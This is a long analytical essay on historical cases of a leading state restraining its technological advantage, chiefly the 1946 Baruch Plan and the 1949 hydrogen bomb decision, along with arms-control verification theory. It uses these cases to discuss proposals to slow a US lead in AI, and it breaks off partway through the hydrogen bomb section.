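# Historical cases of a leading state restraining its own technological advantage, and what they suggest about an AI lead

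## What it means for a leading state to hold back

A state that leads its rivals in a dangerous technology can keep developing it, or it can give up part of its advantage for the sake of safety, stability or an agreement. The United States has faced that choice repeatedly since 1945. It was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, and in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed atomic energy to an international authority. President Truman then ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, against the recommendation of the government's scientific advisers on atomic weapons. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to destroy incoming warheads, and both have at times stopped testing anti-satellite weapons. The leader gave up very different things in these cases, so it helps to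 define a few terms first.

### A lead is a length of time

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose two countries each improve by one step a year, with the leader at step 10 and the rival at step 8. The lead is two years, and it stays at two years as long as both keep that pace. If the leader stops and the rival does not, the rival catches up after two years and moves ahead in the third. If the leader instead slows to half speed, the rival catches up after four years, when both are at step 12.

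Spending a lead means slowing or stopping while ahead and using the time for safety work, so that the rival partly catches up. A leader working at half speed takes four years to do what it could have done in two, so it finishes two years late. Stopping completely for two years causes the same delay. A two-year lead therefore allows two years of delay in total, however the leader divides it.

A rival's speed often depends on the leader's, though the reasoning above assumes it doesn't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind American AI, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if Chinese developers could not benefit from following American ones, which the article calls "drafting". In the example above, a rival that slowed to half a step a year once it had nobody to copy would need four years to reach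 step 10, so the leader would lose less by pausing than it seemed. The size of this effect is uncertain because the larger ChinaTalk figure rests on an estimate of how much of a lead the American advantage in computing power should provide. A pause may also speed the rival up, if the rival sees it as an opportunity and puts in more money and people.

A government acts on an estimate of its lead, because it cannot observe the lead directly. It bases that estimate on intelligence about a rival that has good reason to hide or exaggerate its progress.

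### What exactly the leader gives up

Restraint is a leading state's decision not to research, test, build, deploy or use a technology it could have. A state can hold back at one of these stages while racing ahead at another. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, yet the nuclear powers went on to build tens of thousands of them. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left its parties free to test underground and to make as many warheads as they liked.

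Writers on the subject define restraint differently. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), a survey of technologies that states delayed or abandoned, uses the term for an indefinite decision not to develop a technology, or at least not to deploy it. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a restrained United States may still acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI, but it does not use that AI to threaten another country's survival. The paper treats a decision not to develop such AI as a different policy. Unlike a leader that is restrained in Maas's sense, this United States may give up no capability, and its rival would have to rely on its promise not to make such threats.

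A leader generally gives up more by holding back at an early stage. A government with a finished weapon in storage can reverse its decision quickly, whereas one that never did the research would have to do it first. Early restraint is also harder for a rival to confirm, because satellite photographs can show that a missile field is empty but not that a research programme does not exist.

The loss also depends on whether the leader has a substitute, meaning another weapon or capability that does the same job. A country with enough long-range missiles gives up little when it cancels a bomber. Maas points out that states have dropped some technologies because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and a few because of real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. Maas adds that it can be hard to tell which motive was at work. This is a serious problem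 for anyone looking for precedents, because giving up a weapon that has a good substitute is weak evidence that a state would give up one that has none.

A hedge is the research, facilities or stocks that a leader keeps so that it can resume if the rival moves ahead. Hedges make restraint less risky, because the leader would not lose everything if it misjudged the rival. They also make restraint less convincing. Scientists who study a forbidden weapon to defend against it also learn much about how to make it, and a foreign intelligence service may be unable to tell that work from preparation to cheat.

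### Waiting for the rival, and checking on it

A leading state can restrain itself unilaterally, without waiting for a rival to do the same, or reciprocally, on condition that the rival accepts a matching limit. The two overlap when a leader stops alone but announces that it will start again unless the other side stops as well. Sceptics doubt both kinds of restraint. They argue that a state acting alone will not give up a strong advantage, and that states acting together cannot negotiate, monitor and enforce a ban on something so valuable. Maas reports these arguments but thinks them too pessimistic.

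Reciprocal restraint needs verification, the means by which one side checks that the other keeps to a limit. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors see too much. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating their way to the same outcome. The usual explanation for why they seldom do is fear of secret cheating, which is incomplete in Coe and Vaynman's view because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in.

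In their model one state might arm and another watches it. In each round the first state can secretly invest in arms at a cost $k$, and the investment succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. Without inspectors, a limit can hold only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here $S$ is the surplus that the two sides save by keeping the agreement, $G$ is how much better off the cheater is if it becomes armed than if the agreement has collapsed, and $\delta$, a number below 1, is the weight given to the next round relative to this one. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the watcher detects the attempt or because the new weapons appear. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus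 its cost. If, for illustration, the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and a one-in-five chance of detection, the cheating comes to light 28 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of detection to four in five raises that figure to 82 per cent, so a much smaller reward is enough to deter cheating.

Inspectors raise $\tau$, but they may also discover where a base is weak or how good the permitted weapons are, which would help the inspecting state in a war. A workable limit therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating without making the inspected state unsafe, and for some weapons no level of openness does both. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three historical cases. On their reading, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.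 The most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only the construction of capital ships, the largest warships, which foreign spies could track without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives domestic politics a larger role. By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismology. Each government had decided how much doubt it could accept. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman would reply that hawks' demands for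 access cause bitter disputes only because the other side cannot safely grant it. The 1963 talks fit either account, since the two governments were bargaining over a number and the inspections did create an opportunity for espionage.

Breakout is a sudden or secret advance past an agreed limit. How dangerous it is depends on how far a cheater can get before the other side notices and responds. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can arm only modestly in any one round, which gives the other side time to react. Where a single fast step would be decisive, detection is worth much less than their inequality suggests. Daley makes this point about AI, arguing that monitors get no warning if they learn of a forbidden training run (the computation that produces a model) only after the developers have finished the model and copied it.

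### Why a rival may distrust the offer

Suppose the leader, at step 10, proposes to the rival, at step 8, that both stop where they are. The terms are the same for both states but favor the leader, because the rival stays two years behind and can't catch up for as long as the agreement lasts. A ban on testing can have the same effect. If the leader has finished its tests and the rival has not begun, the ban hardly limits the leader but may keep the rival from developing the weapon.

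Rivals have grounds for this suspicion. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control agreements: disarmament, stability (by limiting weapons that reward whoever strikes first), and advantage. A state seeking advantage can set stricter limits for its rival than for itself, as the United States and Britain did between the wars when they held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten allowed to each of them. It can also propose an equal limit on a type of weapon in which its rival is stronger. Maurer finds that policymakers have usually pursued several aims in one agreement, so a leader may sincerely want stability while also seeking advantage. He also defends advantage as a coherent way to prevent war, provided that the stronger state is the peaceful one, but the other state has little reason to accept that premise.

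A leader that promises only not to *use* its advantage faces different problems. Patell and Guest describe two, which they call power shift and type shift. Power shift means that the leader makes its promise while other countries can still punish it, but is tempted to break the promise later, when perhaps they cannot. Type shift means that governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them, so present sincerity is a poor guide to future conduct. Making a sacrifice up front to demonstrate good faith does not help much. An aggressive leader needs its rivals to stay quiet until it is strong enough, so it will make the same sacrifice as a benign one, and the rivals cannot tell the two apart.

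That argument is strongest for an advantage so great that its owner could dictate terms indefinitely. Patell and Guest say AI may never provide such an advantage. They expect reassurance to be easier when a rival is unsure that the leader will gain one, or thinks that the lead will be temporary. A leader with a modest military advantage still has to deal with other countries after it breaks its word.

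The leader may not want a deal. In Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the first condition for an agreement, ahead of any technical question about enforcement, is that both sides are open to one in principle. Each side then weighs the shared benefit against its wish for the best terms. Daley argues that even an exchange of warnings is not worthwhile for a state that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly. The leader would have no incentive to take part in monitoring that the country behind would welcome.

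### What to ask of each case

Comparing the cases requires the same facts about each. The first is how large the lead was and how large the leader believed it to be, since a pause that is easy for a government that thinks it is ten years ahead may look reckless to one that thinks it is two years ahead. The second is which stage the leader limited, from research through to use. The third is what the leader lost by doing so and what substitute it kept, since a state that renounces a weapon its generals never wanted shows much less restraint than one that gives up a weapon over their objections.

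It also matters whether the limit depended on the rival accepting the same one, whether either side could check the other's compliance, how long the limit lasted, and what the rival did in the meantime. The rival's conduct is often the hardest of these to interpret. A rival that kept building after the leader stopped may have been exploiting the leader's restraint, or it may never have believed the restraint was real. Better verification would address disbelief more readily than exploitation.

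People concerned with AI ask about these cases because the United States is ahead in AI and some of them want it to give up part of that lead. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent of them. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make the models reliably do what people intend. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he also thinks American companies can slow down only within their lead over China. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a stop or a pause but calls for legal speed limits. Other plans need a longer lead than the six or seven months ChinaTalk estimates. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes one called "burn the lead" that calls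 for at least a year, and Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) includes one that uses one to three years. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because, in his words, "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and keep Washington's monopoly at the frontier.

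## The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945–1949

### How long the lead was, and how long it seemed

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, tested the first one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In 1945 nobody in Washington could know how long the lead would last, and the best-informed officials gave estimates that differed by a factor of five.

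Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that Conant called Groves's figure "highly unsafe".

Groves thought Soviet industry was too crude to build an atomic bomb. He also believed that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore and that the United States and its allies could buy up most of the ore elsewhere. In December 1945 he claimed that the trust they had set up to do this controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. Because the trust was a state secret, he did not have to show the basis for his estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of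 these years, argue that Groves's view prevailed because of secrecy. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find high-grade ore, but security rules kept them from pressing the point, and President Truman came to share Groves's confidence. The cost of a bomb programme was a smaller obstacle than it seemed. Zaidi and Dafoe credit Carl Shulman with the observation that Soviet economic output in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project.

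Confidence in a long lead affected other decisions. An American war plan called Pincher assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests.

The United States also made it easier for the Soviet Union to follow. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked and was developed. Wu says the report held too little to help a rival, but Zaidi and Dafoe, who could draw on later research into the Soviet programme, report that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation and that Soviet scientists found it useful. Spies supplied more information, but by 1970 the physicist Herbert York, whom Wu quotes, was no longer sure that espionage explained most of the Soviet speed. He noted that anything is easier to do a second time, even for someone who knows only that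 it can be done.

### From Bohr's warning to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The first proposals to share control of the atomic bomb came before the bomb existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control of atomic weapons and the science and materials behind them. Bohr predicted an arms race if they did not, but he never explained how control would work. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

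In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They proposed that governments share all scientific information, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and admit inspectors from an international organisation.

Stimson's view changed every few months. In December 1944 he wanted a "real quid pro quo" for any atomic information, such as freer government inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he had dropped this demand and proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bombs they had. Some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give Stalin the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Stimson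 was about to retire, so he could propose an idealistic policy at little risk to himself.

Bush's plan of November 1945 supplied the sequence of steps that Stimson's covenant lacked. A United Nations agency would first spread basic scientific information. The UN would then set up inspections, while governments gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union more pliable in negotiations. When he found that it did not, he took up a version of Bush's plan. State Department officials loosened the sequence so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. In Moscow that December, Byrnes presented a proposal that omitted key passages on the stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to restore them.

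The Moscow meeting produced an agreement to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The United States now needed a detailed position, so Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. Acheson recruited a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was the board's physicist. He taught the others how atomic energy worked and then drafted much of their plan, which the State Department released in March 1946 as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

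### Ownership instead of inspection

Lilienthal's consultants rejected the idea of enforcing a ban on atomic bombs by letting each country run its own atomic industry and sending inspectors to check it. Power programs and bomb programs involve many of the same activities. Both mine and refine uranium, and a reactor can produce both power and plutonium, which is a bomb material. The machinery in a refinery looks much the same whatever its purpose, so an inspector has to judge the owner's intentions.

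The consultants thought inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onward, and that the many foreign officials this required would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". They also expected that good scientists would not want to work as policemen, and that without good scientists the inspectors would fall behind the technology. Rival national industries would keep governments suspicious of each other, and a government that suspected another of cheating would have a strong motive to cheat too.

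They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, that would own or run every activity they classed as dangerous. It would own the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and do research on atomic explosives so that nobody could surprise it with a new method. National governments could carry out safer activities, such as running power reactors on fuel from the Authority, under its licence and inspection.

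This changed what counted as a violation. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a national uranium mine breaks the rules whatever the ore is for, and nobody has to guess why the government wants it. The violation would also come years before the country could build a bomb, so other governments would have time to respond. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the plan would have raised the chance of detection.

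The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would start the resulting race far ahead. The United States' lead consisted mostly of the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the people who knew how to run them. The completed plan would have transferred the plants to the Authority and spread much of the knowledge, so the United States would have given up nearly all of its lead.

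Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The first was that "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel, would make the fuel useless for bombs. The report conceded that a capable country could remove the added isotope, and Groves and several scientists attacked the idea soon after publication. Denaturing does not work as the consultants hoped, so the power reactors they meant to leave under national control would have been less safe than they supposed. The second assumption was that rich uranium ore was scarce enough for the Authority to own. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s it had turned out to be too abundant for that. An Authority founded in 1947 would soon have run into both problems.

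The report also did not settle whether the Authority would destroy the existing bombs or the UN would keep them for its own use, and it gave no date for the United States to stop making more. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that the drafters left the fate of the bombs open on purpose, because each answer had powerful opponents.

Surprisingly, this radical plan became the basis of official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the recent war, which had discredited ordinary politics, to widespread fear that the next war would destroy dozens of cities, and to the prestige of the atomic scientists who campaigned for the plan. They add that the coalition behind it was shallow. Byrnes, for instance, set up the committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress.

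### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies who had advised presidents of both parties, to present the American position at the UN. Congress trusted Baruch, which mattered because senators feared that the State Department would give away atomic secrets. Before confirming him, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee obtained his written assurance that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch filled his delegation largely with bankers and refused to be a "messenger boy" for a report that others had written.

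Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. It kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left mining and refining to private companies. It was also tougher on violators, calling for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that could include atomic attack and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch wanted the process to begin with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was in place.

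Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. A treaty would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and all existing bombs would be destroyed within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information, and another would work out how to make sure countries obeyed the ban. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history page, Gromyko wanted governments to consider ways to enforce compliance only after the ban was in force. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

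Baruch had more support at the talks. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that Soviet newspapers had reported that Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico backed the American proposals (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). In July Gromyko said that his government could not accept the proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

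### Who would go first

Both governments said they wanted to eliminate atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of steps. That order determined what each would have if the process broke down partway. The American rows below combine Bush's stages, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and Baruch's opening survey.

| If the process stopped after | The United States would have | The Soviet Union would have |
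|---|---|---|
| American order: survey of raw materials | Its bombs, plants and know-how, and a map of Soviet ore | Its own programme, with its ore supplies exposed |
| American order: disclosure and inspection of plants | Its bombs and plants, and knowledge of Soviet progress | Some American technical information, and plants whose location its rival knew |
| American order: handover of mines and plants | Its bombs, and the Authority's plants on its soil | The Authority's plants on its soil, and no bombs |
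| American order: disposal of the bombs | The Authority's plants on its soil, and experience of building bombs | The Authority's plants on its soil |
| Soviet order: ban and destruction of bombs | Its plants and know-how, and no bombs | Its whole programme, still secret |

Under the American order of steps, the United States could stop at any point before the last one and keep its bombs, along with the information it had gained. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained about it to Truman in July 1946, and his criticism became public in September. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Washington was asking to see both at once, he said, and "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue". *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper,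 asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process.

The order of steps the Soviet Union proposed was just as lopsided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. But the United States would have kept its plants and experienced staff, and it could probably have rebuilt a small stock before the Soviet Union finished its first bomb. An official who believed Groves's estimate that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away should have considered the risk modest. The Soviet army made that risk unacceptable. American forces were too small to defend Europe without the bomb, so even a short period without it looked dangerous.

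As a compromise, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the survey began. That would have answered *Pravda*'s question and still left the United States as the only country with atomic bombs, but neither American plan included it. It might not have been enough, because Soviet leaders had a deeper objection to the survey and the inspections. These would have shown the United States where to find Soviet mines and plants, and some American generals were in favour of bombing them. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have told the United States enough to feel safe without seeming to the Soviet Union to threaten its existence. This is an extreme case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because one side had the bomb and the other depended on secrecy to protect its attempt to get one.

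Baruch spent much of his effort on trying to remove the veto, which mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. The only real sanction was the threat of war, which no voting rule could provide or remove. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to drop the demand. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto because the United States and its friends had a majority in the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be an American one.

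### The vote and the end of the talks

In the autumn of 1946 the UN commission's scientists looked at whether control was technically possible and found nothing in the available facts to suggest it was not. The Soviet member went along with this but called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the information had come from the United States and he considered it incomplete.

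Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of 1946. In the last days of December, the commission approved a report based largely on his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Baruch and his staff resigned. In March 1947 the Security Council sent the matter back to the commission.

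The talks went on for almost three more years. In June 1947 Gromyko presented a Soviet control plan, which Time magazine called "cut from old cloth". A second report in September 1947 again won ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. Several Americans who had shaped the original plan wanted to withdraw, and Oppenheimer asked Baruch's successor to end the negotiations. America's allies opposed leaving, and Wu quotes a historian's judgement that the talks continued "because world opinion would not let them stop". In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed its reports in the Security Council that summer, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 in a non-binding resolution. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the Soviet test.

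### What the United States did in the meantime

The United States offered to give up the bomb at the end of a long process, and it did not restrain its research, testing or production in the meantime. In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, American forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on warships. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests to rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted a larger role in atomic weapons. They may well be right, but Soviet diplomats had no reason to find that explanation reassuring.

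Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act, in the same month. It put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and its supporters hoped that civilian control would make American offers more believable abroad. It also created a category of secrets called "restricted data" and set punishments for anyone who passed such data on to help a foreign country. The law forbade any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. Even Britain, which had contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project under a secret wartime agreement, could no longer get practical help.

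The act does not prove that the offer was insincere. Under one section, an international agreement on atomic energy would override any conflicting part of the law once Congress or the Senate had approved it. Wu reads this as a sign that Congress was prepared for international control. But the need for approval also meant that Baruch could promise very little on his own authority. Any early disclosure of American industrial information that might have balanced the Soviet survey would have needed a vote in Congress, which a spy scandal had alarmed that February.

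The United States had about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. The two bombs it exploded at Bikini were a sizeable part of its stock at the time. The low early numbers did not reflect restraint. In January 1946 military planners drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, including reserves. They could write such a plan because Groves's secrecy kept even them from knowing how few bombs existed. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the number in 1947.

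The United States did cut its conventional forces quickly. By April 1946 the army had discharged nearly seven million people, and by the end of June about three million remained in all the services combined. Many Americans accepted this because they thought the bomb would protect them. In 1945 the United States could have given up its bombs and still had an enormous army, but a year later it relied heavily on the bomb to counter Soviet forces in Europe. Giving up the bomb, as the United States was offering to do, would therefore have weakened it more and more as Baruch's negotiations went on.

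### Preventive war and the ultimatum

The United States could also have used its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb, by attacking or threatening to attack. Its decision not to do so was restraint in Patell and Guest's sense, and was the only kind of restraint it practised throughout these years.

Several prominent people thought American restraint was a mistake. The generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force. The political scientist James Burnham wanted the United States to subvert the Soviet state and, if that failed, to bomb its military targets. The columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop argued for preventive war in print. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with a long record of pacifism, wanted the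 United States to threaten war as part of a scheme for world peace. A member of one of his audiences remembered him going further and arguing that America should strike while the Soviet Union had no bomb, because a war between two atomic powers was bound to come sooner or later and would be far worse than anything before it.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the government did not follow this advice. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack went against American principles. Officials also believed they could contain Soviet expansion with alliances and economic aid such as the Marshall Plan, and the military generally thought Moscow wanted to avoid war.

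The attack might not have worked either. American planners did not know where most of the targets were, and they had few bombs, which were hard to assemble and deliver. The Soviet Union still had 175 divisions after demobilisation. A strike on its atomic plants would probably have started a general war, in which Soviet troops would have overrun much of Europe and held it for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe give rough estimates for such a war of millions of Soviet dead and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.

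The United States held back partly because it did not want to attack and partly because it could not attack effectively, and the evidence does not show how much each reason mattered. Overconfidence also played a part, because officials who expected the monopoly to last for many years were unwilling to bargain it away and saw no need to fight to preserve it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a strike would have become a realistic option if Washington had been more alarmed about Soviet progress and had known where the plants were. Public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the monopoly had already ended.

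### Sincere offer or safe propaganda

Historians disagree about whether the United States made its offer sincerely, and the answer depends a good deal on which Americans one means. Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and their colleagues by every indication believed that their plan could work. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let them develop it, but by the middle of the year Soviet pressure on Iran and Turkey had convinced him that concessions were useless, and he lost interest. In Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, both governments were by then negotiating for propaganda purposes.

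Baruch's motives are harder to determine. The historian Shane Maddock presents the view that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy. The more common reading is that he thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and was content with no deal if Moscow refused because the American monopoly would continue. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes him as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted: "After all, we've got it and they haven't". Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

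A leading state can sincerely want an agreement on its own terms and still prefer no agreement to one on any other terms. This describes Baruch's conduct better than calling his offer simply sincere or insincere. He would have accepted a plan in which the Authority ran the mines and the United States destroyed its bombs last, but he would not make concessions to win Stalin over because he thought delay favored the United States. He would have seen a much stronger case for compromise if he had believed Bush and Conant's estimate that the American lead would last only three or four years.

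A better offer would have mattered only if Stalin might have accepted it. Documents from Stalin's personal files, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Stalin followed the negotiations closely and that the Soviet position shifted in the autumn of 1946. On 12 October, Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it appeared to oppose any verification. On 28 October, Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On 7 November, Molotov, the foreign minister, asked permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the proposal two days later.

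These cables are weaker evidence that a deal was within reach than they seem on their own. The inspectors Stalin approved would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto, and Molotov asked for them because the Americans were exploiting the Soviet silence on control. The dispute about order also continued. A draft directive to Soviet delegates from November 1948 described production quotas for atomic energy as useless until a ban on atomic weapons was in place.

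Stalin's conduct outside the UN is stronger evidence. He ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the negotiations did not slow it. Holloway concludes that the close attention Stalin and Molotov paid to the talks does not show that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped them do that. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin was equally sure Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but his account agrees with what Stalin was doing at the time.

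Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the Soviet evidence is thinner than the American, but they judge that the failure had so many causes that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have prevented it. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, a rough balance of forces between the two countries, or leaders on both sides who were far more afraid of an arms race. The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

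## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, and officials in Washington looked for a response. Most of their proposals were to expand existing work by finding more uranium, making more atomic bombs, and developing more ways to deliver them. A smaller group wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The group included the physicist Edward Teller, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The government's scientific advisers advised against starting the programme, but President Truman overruled them.

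### What the new bomb would add

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms, chiefly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion starts only at extreme temperatures, so the bomb needs a fission explosion to ignite it. Deuterium is cheap, and once ignition is solved, a designer can make the explosion larger by adding more of it. Scientists in 1949 expected the proposed hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

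The destruction would grow more slowly than the energy. The radius of blast damage increases roughly with the cube root of the energy $E$, so the damaged area $A$ follows

$$A \propto E^{2/3}$$

A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore devastates only about 100 times the area, and one with 100 times the energy only about 20 times the area. If the United States could deliver enough of its existing atomic bombs, they could substitute for at least the first few hydrogen bombs.

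### The advisers' recommendation

The AEC put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. The committee's report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) called for restraint only on the hydrogen bomb. It recommended more effort on atomic weapons for battlefield use and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material. It also supported the "booster", which uses a small amount of fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

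All eight members opposed an all-out effort to develop the Super at that time, though they gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of success within five years. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, cites this estimate against the later charge that Oppenheimer exaggerated the technical difficulties to support a moral objection.

The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit itself to not building the bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex that favoured an unconditional commitment never to build it. They thought its only purpose was to devastate a vast area and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but they thought an American programme would not deter it. If the Soviet Union used the bomb against the United States, they argued, American atomic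 bombs could do comparable damage in return. They hoped an American example would help limit the destructiveness of war.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. Their moral language was stronger, but they also wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. The main report describes this as a commitment conditional on the Soviet reply. The annex is less clear, because in it Fermi and Rabi ask Truman to condemn the weapon outright and issue the invitation at the same time.

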